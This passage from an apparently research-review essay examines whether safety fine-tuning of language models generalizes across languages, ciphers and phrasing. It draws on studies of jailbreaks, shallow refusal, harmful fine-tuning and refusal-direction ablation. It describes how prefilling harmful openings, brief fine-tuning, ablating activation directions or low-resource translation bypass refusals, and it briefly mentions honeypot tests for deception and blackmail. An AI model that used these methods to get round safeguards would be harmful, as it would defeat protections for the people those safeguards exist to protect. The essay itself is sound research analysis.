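In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also reduced the failure on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for and in multi-turn audits, which would be unlikely if tuning never carried to new content.

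This seems to conflict with the honeypot result, but the agents optimized several benchmarks for each failure at once, while Kutasov and colleagues' honeypots all followed one pattern. Benchmarks usually differ in format, so using several makes any one format less useful as a cue. The held-out tests also measured the same failure as the training did, and reducing deception in a new conversation requires less generalization than improving behaviour in general by training on blackmail.

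Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that different harms have something in common. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, they collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and estimated how much removing each weight would lower the probability of those answers. They excluded weights that mattered for ordinary instructions and set the most important of the rest to zero. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights sharply reduced the harmful help that jailbreaks could obtain, with limited damage to other abilities.

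To test transfer, they chose the weights using one type of harm and tested the model on another, leaving out any training prompts that involved both. Weights chosen from answers about malware also mattered for hate speech, instructions for physical harm, and adult content. The effect was substantial for nearly every pair of categories. The weights for two kinds of harm overlapped considerably, while the weights for harm and for trivia questions hardly overlapped.

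Orgad and colleagues found that harmful and harmless abilities were easier to separate in tuned models than in their base models. When they tested the published stages of Olmo 3, they could impair harmful answers beyond the effect of refusal only from preference training onwards. They conclude that alignment fine-tuning reorganizes how a model produces harmful text, even though its refusals remain easy to bypass. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning teaches a separate lesson for each topic.

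But the experiment examines how models produce harmful answers after refusal has failed, and a model could have one mechanism for writing those answers and many unrelated triggers for refusing. The pruned models could still recognise and refuse harmful requests, which suggests that the mechanisms for refusing and for writing harmful answers are largely distinct. The categories also shared a style, since the pruned weights were selected using answers to AdvBench's direct English commands. The result therefore supports transfer across content within a style but doesn't show whether transfer also occurs across styles.

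Refusal also tends to fail broadly. Removing it for one kind of request can remove it for other kinds, and in other languages. If a model had learned a separate rule for every topic and language, damage to one rule should have left most of the others intact.

### The four cases with evidence

The table returns to the four combinations of content and style, with the most informative results for each.

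| | Style seen in tuning | New style |
|---|---|---|
| **Content seen in tuning** | Honeypot training cut misalignment on similar tests from 22% to about 1% | English tuning cut mGPT's toxic continuations from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages; after harmless training in a cipher, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 1.7% of plain requests and 40.3% of ciphered ones |
| **New content** | Tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 50 past-tense requests cut the success rate of 50 others from 74% to as low as zero | Advice in chats cut misalignment in autonomous tasks from 22% to about 1%; honeypot training did not improve a broader audit |

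The top right cell contains a success and a failure, so even the better-supported half of the reverse pattern depends on the behaviour and the style. Translating text into a well-represented language is a smaller change for a model than encoding it in a cipher, and training against toxicity may transfer more easily than training to refuse. The toxicity result comes from a reasonably well matched experiment. For refusal, the cleanest test would be the one suggested for ciphers, with safety training in plain English only.

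The bottom left cell matches its label least well. The 50 test requests were new, but they came from the same benchmark as the training requests, and that benchmark covers few categories of harm. A proper test of content shift would leave whole categories, such as fraud or harassment, out of the training data and use them only for testing, in the same wording and format as the rest. It would also need harmless requests in that wording, to check for over-refusal.

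The bottom right cell also lacks a matched experiment, because the honeypot and advice data differ in format, situation, answer quality and size. More importantly, no two cells come from the same model with the same tuning. Comparing cells would mix the effects of style and content with differences between toxicity, refusal and blackmail, so the table can't show whether style or content is the greater obstacle. A study could show this by tuning one model once on a limited set of harms in a limited set of styles, then testing it in all four cells.

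## What the tuning changes inside the model

Researchers call alignment fine-tuning superficial in two senses, and neither implies the other. The first is that tuning mainly changes the style of a model's answers, such as tone and layout, and adds little knowledge or ability. The second is that what the model learned in tuning depends on how a request is phrased, so rewording or translating the request can undo the tuned behaviour.

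Suppose a company tunes two chatbots to keep employees' home addresses private. Tuning changes only how the first chatbot opens its answers, so that it begins with an apology whenever someone asks for an address. It recognises these requests through what it learned in pretraining, so it apologises whatever style they are written in, including Welsh and rhyme. The second chatbot learns a great deal of privacy law during tuning and can discuss it at length. But its training examples were all in formal English, and it applies the law only to requests written that way. It therefore gives out an address when asked in rhyme, even though it learned far more from tuning than the first chatbot did.

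### One thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

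On 300 prompts, people judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, in 65%. The model also did better than one tuned on 52,000 examples. This is good evidence that a little data can teach a model to give answers people like.

LIMA is much weaker evidence about refusal, because only 13 of its 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious. The tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to answer unsafely when the intent was implicit. This hints that its safety depends on how a request is worded, but ten prompts are too few to establish that.

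### Which words tuning changes

Human preferences show only indirectly what tuning changed. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared tuned models with their base models word by word. They let the tuned model answer a query q, always taking its most probable token, to get an answer o₁, o₂, and so on. At each position they gave the base model the same query and the same answer so far, and looked up how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice:

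ηₜ = rank of oₜ in P_base( · | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

A rank of 1 means the two models agree. Across 1,000 queries, the tuned model's token ranked first for the base model 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly greetings, connecting words, list markers, apologies and safety warnings. Words that carried facts rarely ranked that low. Lin and colleagues also found that a base model given a system prompt and three worked examples in an assistant's style could match or beat some tuned models, with no change to its weights.

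The 77.7% sounds like near-identity, but the base model receives the tuned model's words at every step. If disagreements were spread evenly and the base model wrote alone, it would first depart from the tuned answer after about

1 / (1 − 0.777) ≈ 4.5

tokens. In fact disagreements cluster at the start, so it would usually depart even sooner, and after that the two answers could go anywhere.

Counting apologies as style also hides the fact that, although few tokens change, one of them can turn an answer into a refusal. Replacing "However" with "But" has little effect on the reader, whereas an answer that begins with "sorry" instead of "here" may withhold everything the user asked for.

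### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested how the opening words of a refusal affect the rest of a model's answer. They used 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful. The tuned Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock refusals. Its base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but when the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both base models had evidently learned in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to help.

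To see where tuning had made a difference, the researchers took harmful answers from a jailbroken model and measured, at each position k, how far apart the tuned and base models' predictions were:

D_k = Σ P_tuned(w) · log [P_tuned(w) / P_base(w)]

The sum runs over every possible next token w, given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small afterwards. Making tuned models begin with longer portions of a harmful answer raised the share of harmful continuations from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning could undo the safeguard quickly for the same reason. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed the model's first few tokens most.

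Qi and colleagues attribute this "shallow safety alignment" to cases that training leaves out. People who write example refusals don't begin with harmful help and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for continuing a harmful answer, because it never starts one. Training on examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal extended the effect of tuning to later tokens and often made the model more robust.

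This fits the results on lists and Base64, where the model may also have lost the usual opening of a refusal. But the experiment with supplied openings does not show what determines which requests receive one. A base model forced to begin with an apology would presumably refuse to give a bread recipe too. The tuned model has learned to apologise for only some requests. Even if tuning changes only a handful of output tokens, that change could depend on the presence of a hazard word or on a sophisticated judgement of harm.

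### What a new final layer can recover

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. A model's layers turn the text so far, x, into a vector f(x), and a final matrix W turns that vector into a score for each possible next token. The researchers kept all the base model's layers and trained only an adjustment to the final matrix,

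scores = (W + ΔW) · f(x)

so that the predictions came as close as possible to the tuned model's. The adjustment can change which words the base model picks but not how it processes the text. Whatever the adjustment recovers, they count as superficial.

The table shows their results for Llama 2. It also includes base models tuned in the manner of LIMA.

| Model | Mathematics problems solved (%) | True and informative answers (%) | Harmful answers on AdvBench (%) |
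|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7 | 34 | 66 |
| 7B base, adjusted final layer | 14.0 | 66 | 0 |
| 7B chat | 23.0 | 68 | 0 |
| 7B base, LIMA-style tuning | 5.8 | 42 | 84 |
| 13B base | 6.6 | 23 | 80 |
| 13B base, adjusted final layer | 22.6 | 55 | 0 |
| 13B chat | 32.4 | 71 | 0 |
| 13B base, LIMA-style tuning | 11.4 | 51 | 82 |

The new final layer recovered all of the measured gain in safety but only 53% and 62% of the gain in mathematics. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial for safety and less so for reasoning tasks.

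For safety, this means that the base model's processing already supplied whatever the new layer needed to refuse AdvBench requests, but it does not show what that was. AdvBench contains only harmful commands, so a layer that apologised for anything resembling an AdvBench command would also score zero. The gains in mathematics and truthfulness rule out a model that apologises for everything, but not one that refuses harmless questions containing alarming words, or one that complies with harmful requests written in verse.

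The LIMA-style models gave more harmful answers than the base models, by 18 points for the smaller one. A base model often fails to answer at all, and training it to write like a helpful assistant apparently makes it answer more often, even when the request is harmful. Refusal may be easy to teach, but a model doesn't learn it just by learning the style.

### Objections to the hypothesis

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that LIMA's evidence came from preferences between chatbot answers. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. A judge's preferences can therefore reflect the style of an answer rather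 than whether it is correct.

Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting errors had largely levelled off by 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. Accuracy rose roughly as D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. They call the superficial alignment hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, answer that the dispute comes from vague terms. They restate the hypothesis in terms of the shortest program P that reaches a score δ on a task T when it can use a model with weights θ:

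C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with θ ≥ δ }

Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one given a pretrained model. No one can compute C exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on it. A 4,358-bit program, about as long as a short paragraph, brought the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics.

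On this definition, continued gains in accuracy from more data are no objection, since a higher δ may require more information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a final layer can recover. In their tests, training only that layer gave neither short programs nor high accuracy. Post-training made a large difference by their measure. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score, whereas after post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved the score. The post-training data included the training problems for that test, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

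The restatement is an improvement, but it measures only how much information adaptation takes, not what that information is about. A paragraph could contain either a rule about harm that applies in any language or a list of forbidden English words. Moreover, the experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not refusal.

### A direction for harm

Whether tuned behaviour depends on how a request is worded is a question about how the model processes the request before it answers. The most direct evidence comes from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026). When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it but not refused, and the answer looks the same in both cases.

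The study tested three open models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl: ten high-resource languages with over 1% each, seven mid-resource languages, and six low-resource languages with under 0.1% each (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba). Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests, machine-translated from English. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was a refusal.

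| Model | High-resource, harmful / harmless refused (%) | Low-resource, harmful / harmless refused (%) | Selectivity, high / low (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 / 0.9 | 28.8 / 13.5 | 84.7 / 15.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 / 1.7 | 70.3 / 10.1 | 92.8 / 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 / 0.6 | 32.5 / 5.9 | 82.9 / 26.6 |
| Average | 87.9 / 1.1 | 43.9 / 9.8 | 86.8 / 34.1 |

In the middle group, the models refused 78.9% of harmful requests, so refusal declines gradually as language resources decrease. Selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, is 43.9 − 9.8 = 34.1 points in the low-resource languages, which is 52.7 points lower than in the high-resource ones. Of that gap, 44.0 points come from fewer refusals of harmful requests and 8.7 from more refusals of harmless ones.

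The judge's errors make 34.1 an underestimate. People checked 600 of the low-resource answers. The judge had recognised 114 of 127 real refusals (89.8%) and wrongly counted 32 of 473 other answers as refusals (6.8%). If these error rates are the same for harmful and harmless requests, then

true selectivity ≈ 34.1 / (0.898 − 0.068) ≈ 41 points

and the true refusal rate for harmless requests is about 4% rather than 9.8%.

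To look inside the models, Aziz and colleagues recorded h(x), the vector of activations at one layer when the model reaches the last token of a request x. They averaged it over harmful requests to get μ_H and over harmless ones to get μ_N. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, and a request's harmfulness score is its position along that direction:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

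s(x) = h(x) · v

Lu and colleagues built the assistant axis in much the same way, but averaged over characters instead of requests. Aziz and colleagues computed v from only the ten high-resource languages. Removing v from the activations as the models ran cut refusals of harmful requests in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction helps to produce refusal.

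### Lower scores in low-resource languages

The researchers then scored requests in the low-resource languages on the same direction. They measured separation by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 by chance). The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the models seldom refused. The researchers had used no data from these languages to find the direction, so a model's activations evidently carry some information about harm even where its behaviour shows little sign of it.

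What changed was the level of the scores. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average than harmful requests in high-resource ones. The AUC depends only on order, so it doesn't register such a shift. Suppose that a model refuses when the score exceeds 5, and that harmful requests in English score about 9 and harmless ones about 1. If harmful requests in Khmer score about 4 and harmless ones about −2, the two kinds are still easy to tell apart, but the model refuses neither. (The figures are invented.)

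This is the threshold account of a style failure, which predicts that raising every score should bring refusals back. Since v has length 1, adding λv to the activations raises the score by exactly λ:

(h + λv) · v = s + λ

which amounts to lowering the threshold by λ. As predicted, adding the direction restored many refusals in Qwen, and requests in low-resource languages needed a larger λ to reach their highest refusal rate. On harmful requests from IndoSafety, a benchmark in Indonesian and three related regional languages, adding the direction every time raised refusal from 6.0% to 71.5% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 92.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 62.4% in Llama.

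The increase in refusals of harmless requests fits this explanation less well, because models should refuse fewer of them if all harm scores simply fell. Much of the increase may be judging error, and Yoruba accounts for a lot of it (without Yoruba the rate is 6.5%). Models may also refuse some requests because they don't understand them, regardless of any harm score.

### Steering only the harmful requests

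Adding the direction to every request would make a model refuse harmless ones too, as earlier work on the refusal direction showed. Aziz and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the activations, using ten directions from the high-resource languages instead of one. The method adds the harmfulness direction when the classifier labels a request harmful and removes the direction when it labels the request harmless. The table gives selectivity in the six low-resource languages.

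| Model | Unmodified | Classifier trained on high-resource languages | Plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the extra examples, average selectivity rose from 34 to 54.5 points. Only a few examples were needed, which supports the view that the information was already there and mainly needed a new threshold. Llama got worse without them, so the threshold from high-resource languages doesn't always carry over.

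But the title's contrast between failures of action and failures of representation is too simple. The classifier had missed 93.7% of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered, so Gemma's failures came mostly from not separating harmful requests from harmless ones. For Qwen, the classifier had caught 67.8% of the harmful requests it still answered, and the method had steered the model without producing a refusal. In Amharic, the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful requests, but Qwen's refusal rate rose only from 4.4% to 32.2%. Something besides a low score kept Qwen from refusing, possibly an inability to write a coherent refusal in Amharic.

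The classifier's success in this experiment shows that the activations can be used to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model itself may not use that information. The removal experiment is evidence that the model does use it, but that experiment covered only the high-resource languages.

The direction v may also track something other than harm. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and two similar sets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so the two groups differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm. A direction that tracked talk of crime in many languages would separate them well. The IndoSafety results give some reason to suspect this, because the classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and over-reliance on chatbots, where the wording is, according to the study, less direct than in requests about weapons. Harmless requests about dangerous-sounding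 things, translated into the same languages, would be a harder and better test. The probes that Sorokoletova and colleagues trained on poems used summaries of attention rather than these activations, so we don't yet know whether the scores of harmful requests also fall in verse.

### Whether languages share the direction

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* compares refusal directions extracted from different languages. Aziz and colleagues extended its test set of translated requests, PolyRefuse. Removing a direction extracted from German, Chinese or Thai made three models comply with around 90% or more of harmful requests in nearly every language, much as removing the English direction did. The directions were roughly parallel across languages. Yoruba was the exception among 14 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba even before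 any direction was removed. Adding the English direction to Gemma cut compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%, but cut it to zero in most other languages.

Both studies find that languages share a direction, but they explain the failures differently. The earlier one attributes them to weak separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. It measures separation with the silhouette score, which is high when each group is compact and far from the other. The scores were highest in English, but they don't track safety closely. In Llama, German scored 0.22, lower than Yoruba at 0.32, even though the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German. A low silhouette score is also compatible with a high AUC, because groups that overlap in the full space of activations can still be ordered correctly along one direction.

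Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 24.7%, 87.9% and 92.0% of harmful requests in these languages, compared with 4.9% in English. Adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, the two languages in which the model had refused least.

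Ivanova also concludes that directions extracted from Bashkir and Tajik fail to change refusal reliably in any language. That seems right for Bashkir in English, where removing its direction left compliance at 5.9%. It is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, which is

(71.9 − 24.7) / (100 − 24.7) ≈ 63%

of the largest possible rise. The Bashkir direction also lined up with the English one at later layers than the layer used for the test, so a search over layers might have found a stronger effect. The separation between harmful and harmless requests was very weak in both languages, which favours the earlier study's explanation for the hardest cases. But nobody with native command of Bashkir or Tajik checked the machine translations, and a garbled request would also blur the separation.

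### Recognising harm and refusing it

*Refusal Direction is Universal* describes a refusal direction and Aziz and colleagues describe a harmfulness direction, but both subtract the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. In English, the models refuse almost all of the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones, so the subtraction can't separate recognizing harm from preparing to refuse. Requests in low-resource languages help because the models often don't refuse the harmful ones, yet the scores for harmful and harmless requests still differ.

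Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separate the two more directly. They build on a 2025 finding by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, at the last token of the user's own text. Their pairs of requests match closely in topic and sentence form, for example a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis and one to grow tomatoes, which removes most of the confound of topic and style. For each of 11 categories of harm they computed a direction v_c, and then took out the part it shares with the general direction v_g, where v̂_g is v_g scaled to length 1:

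ṽ_c = v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g

They added what was left to the activations for harmless instructions, then measured how often the model said the instruction could cause harm and how often it refused to carry it out. A larger rise in judgements of harm did not always come with more refusals. In Qwen2.5 7B, the direction for hate and harassment raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of the time. The direction for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points, and the model refused 7.1% of the time.

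Across categories, though, directions that made a model recognize more harm usually made it refuse more too, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. So recognizing harm normally leads to refusal, but the link can be weak for particular kinds of harm. Park and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which would miss refusals worded differently. Their result makes it more plausible that a model could recognize harm in an unfamiliar language and still comply, as AfriqueQwen seemed to do with African-language prompts. But their prompts were all in English, and they did not vary the style.

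All these measurements require access to the activations, so they come from open models, none with more than 14 billion parameters. The leading closed models that Lee and colleagues tested had little or no gap between languages. Their harm scores may not fall in the same way, or their developers may have trained them to refuse at lower scores. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right.
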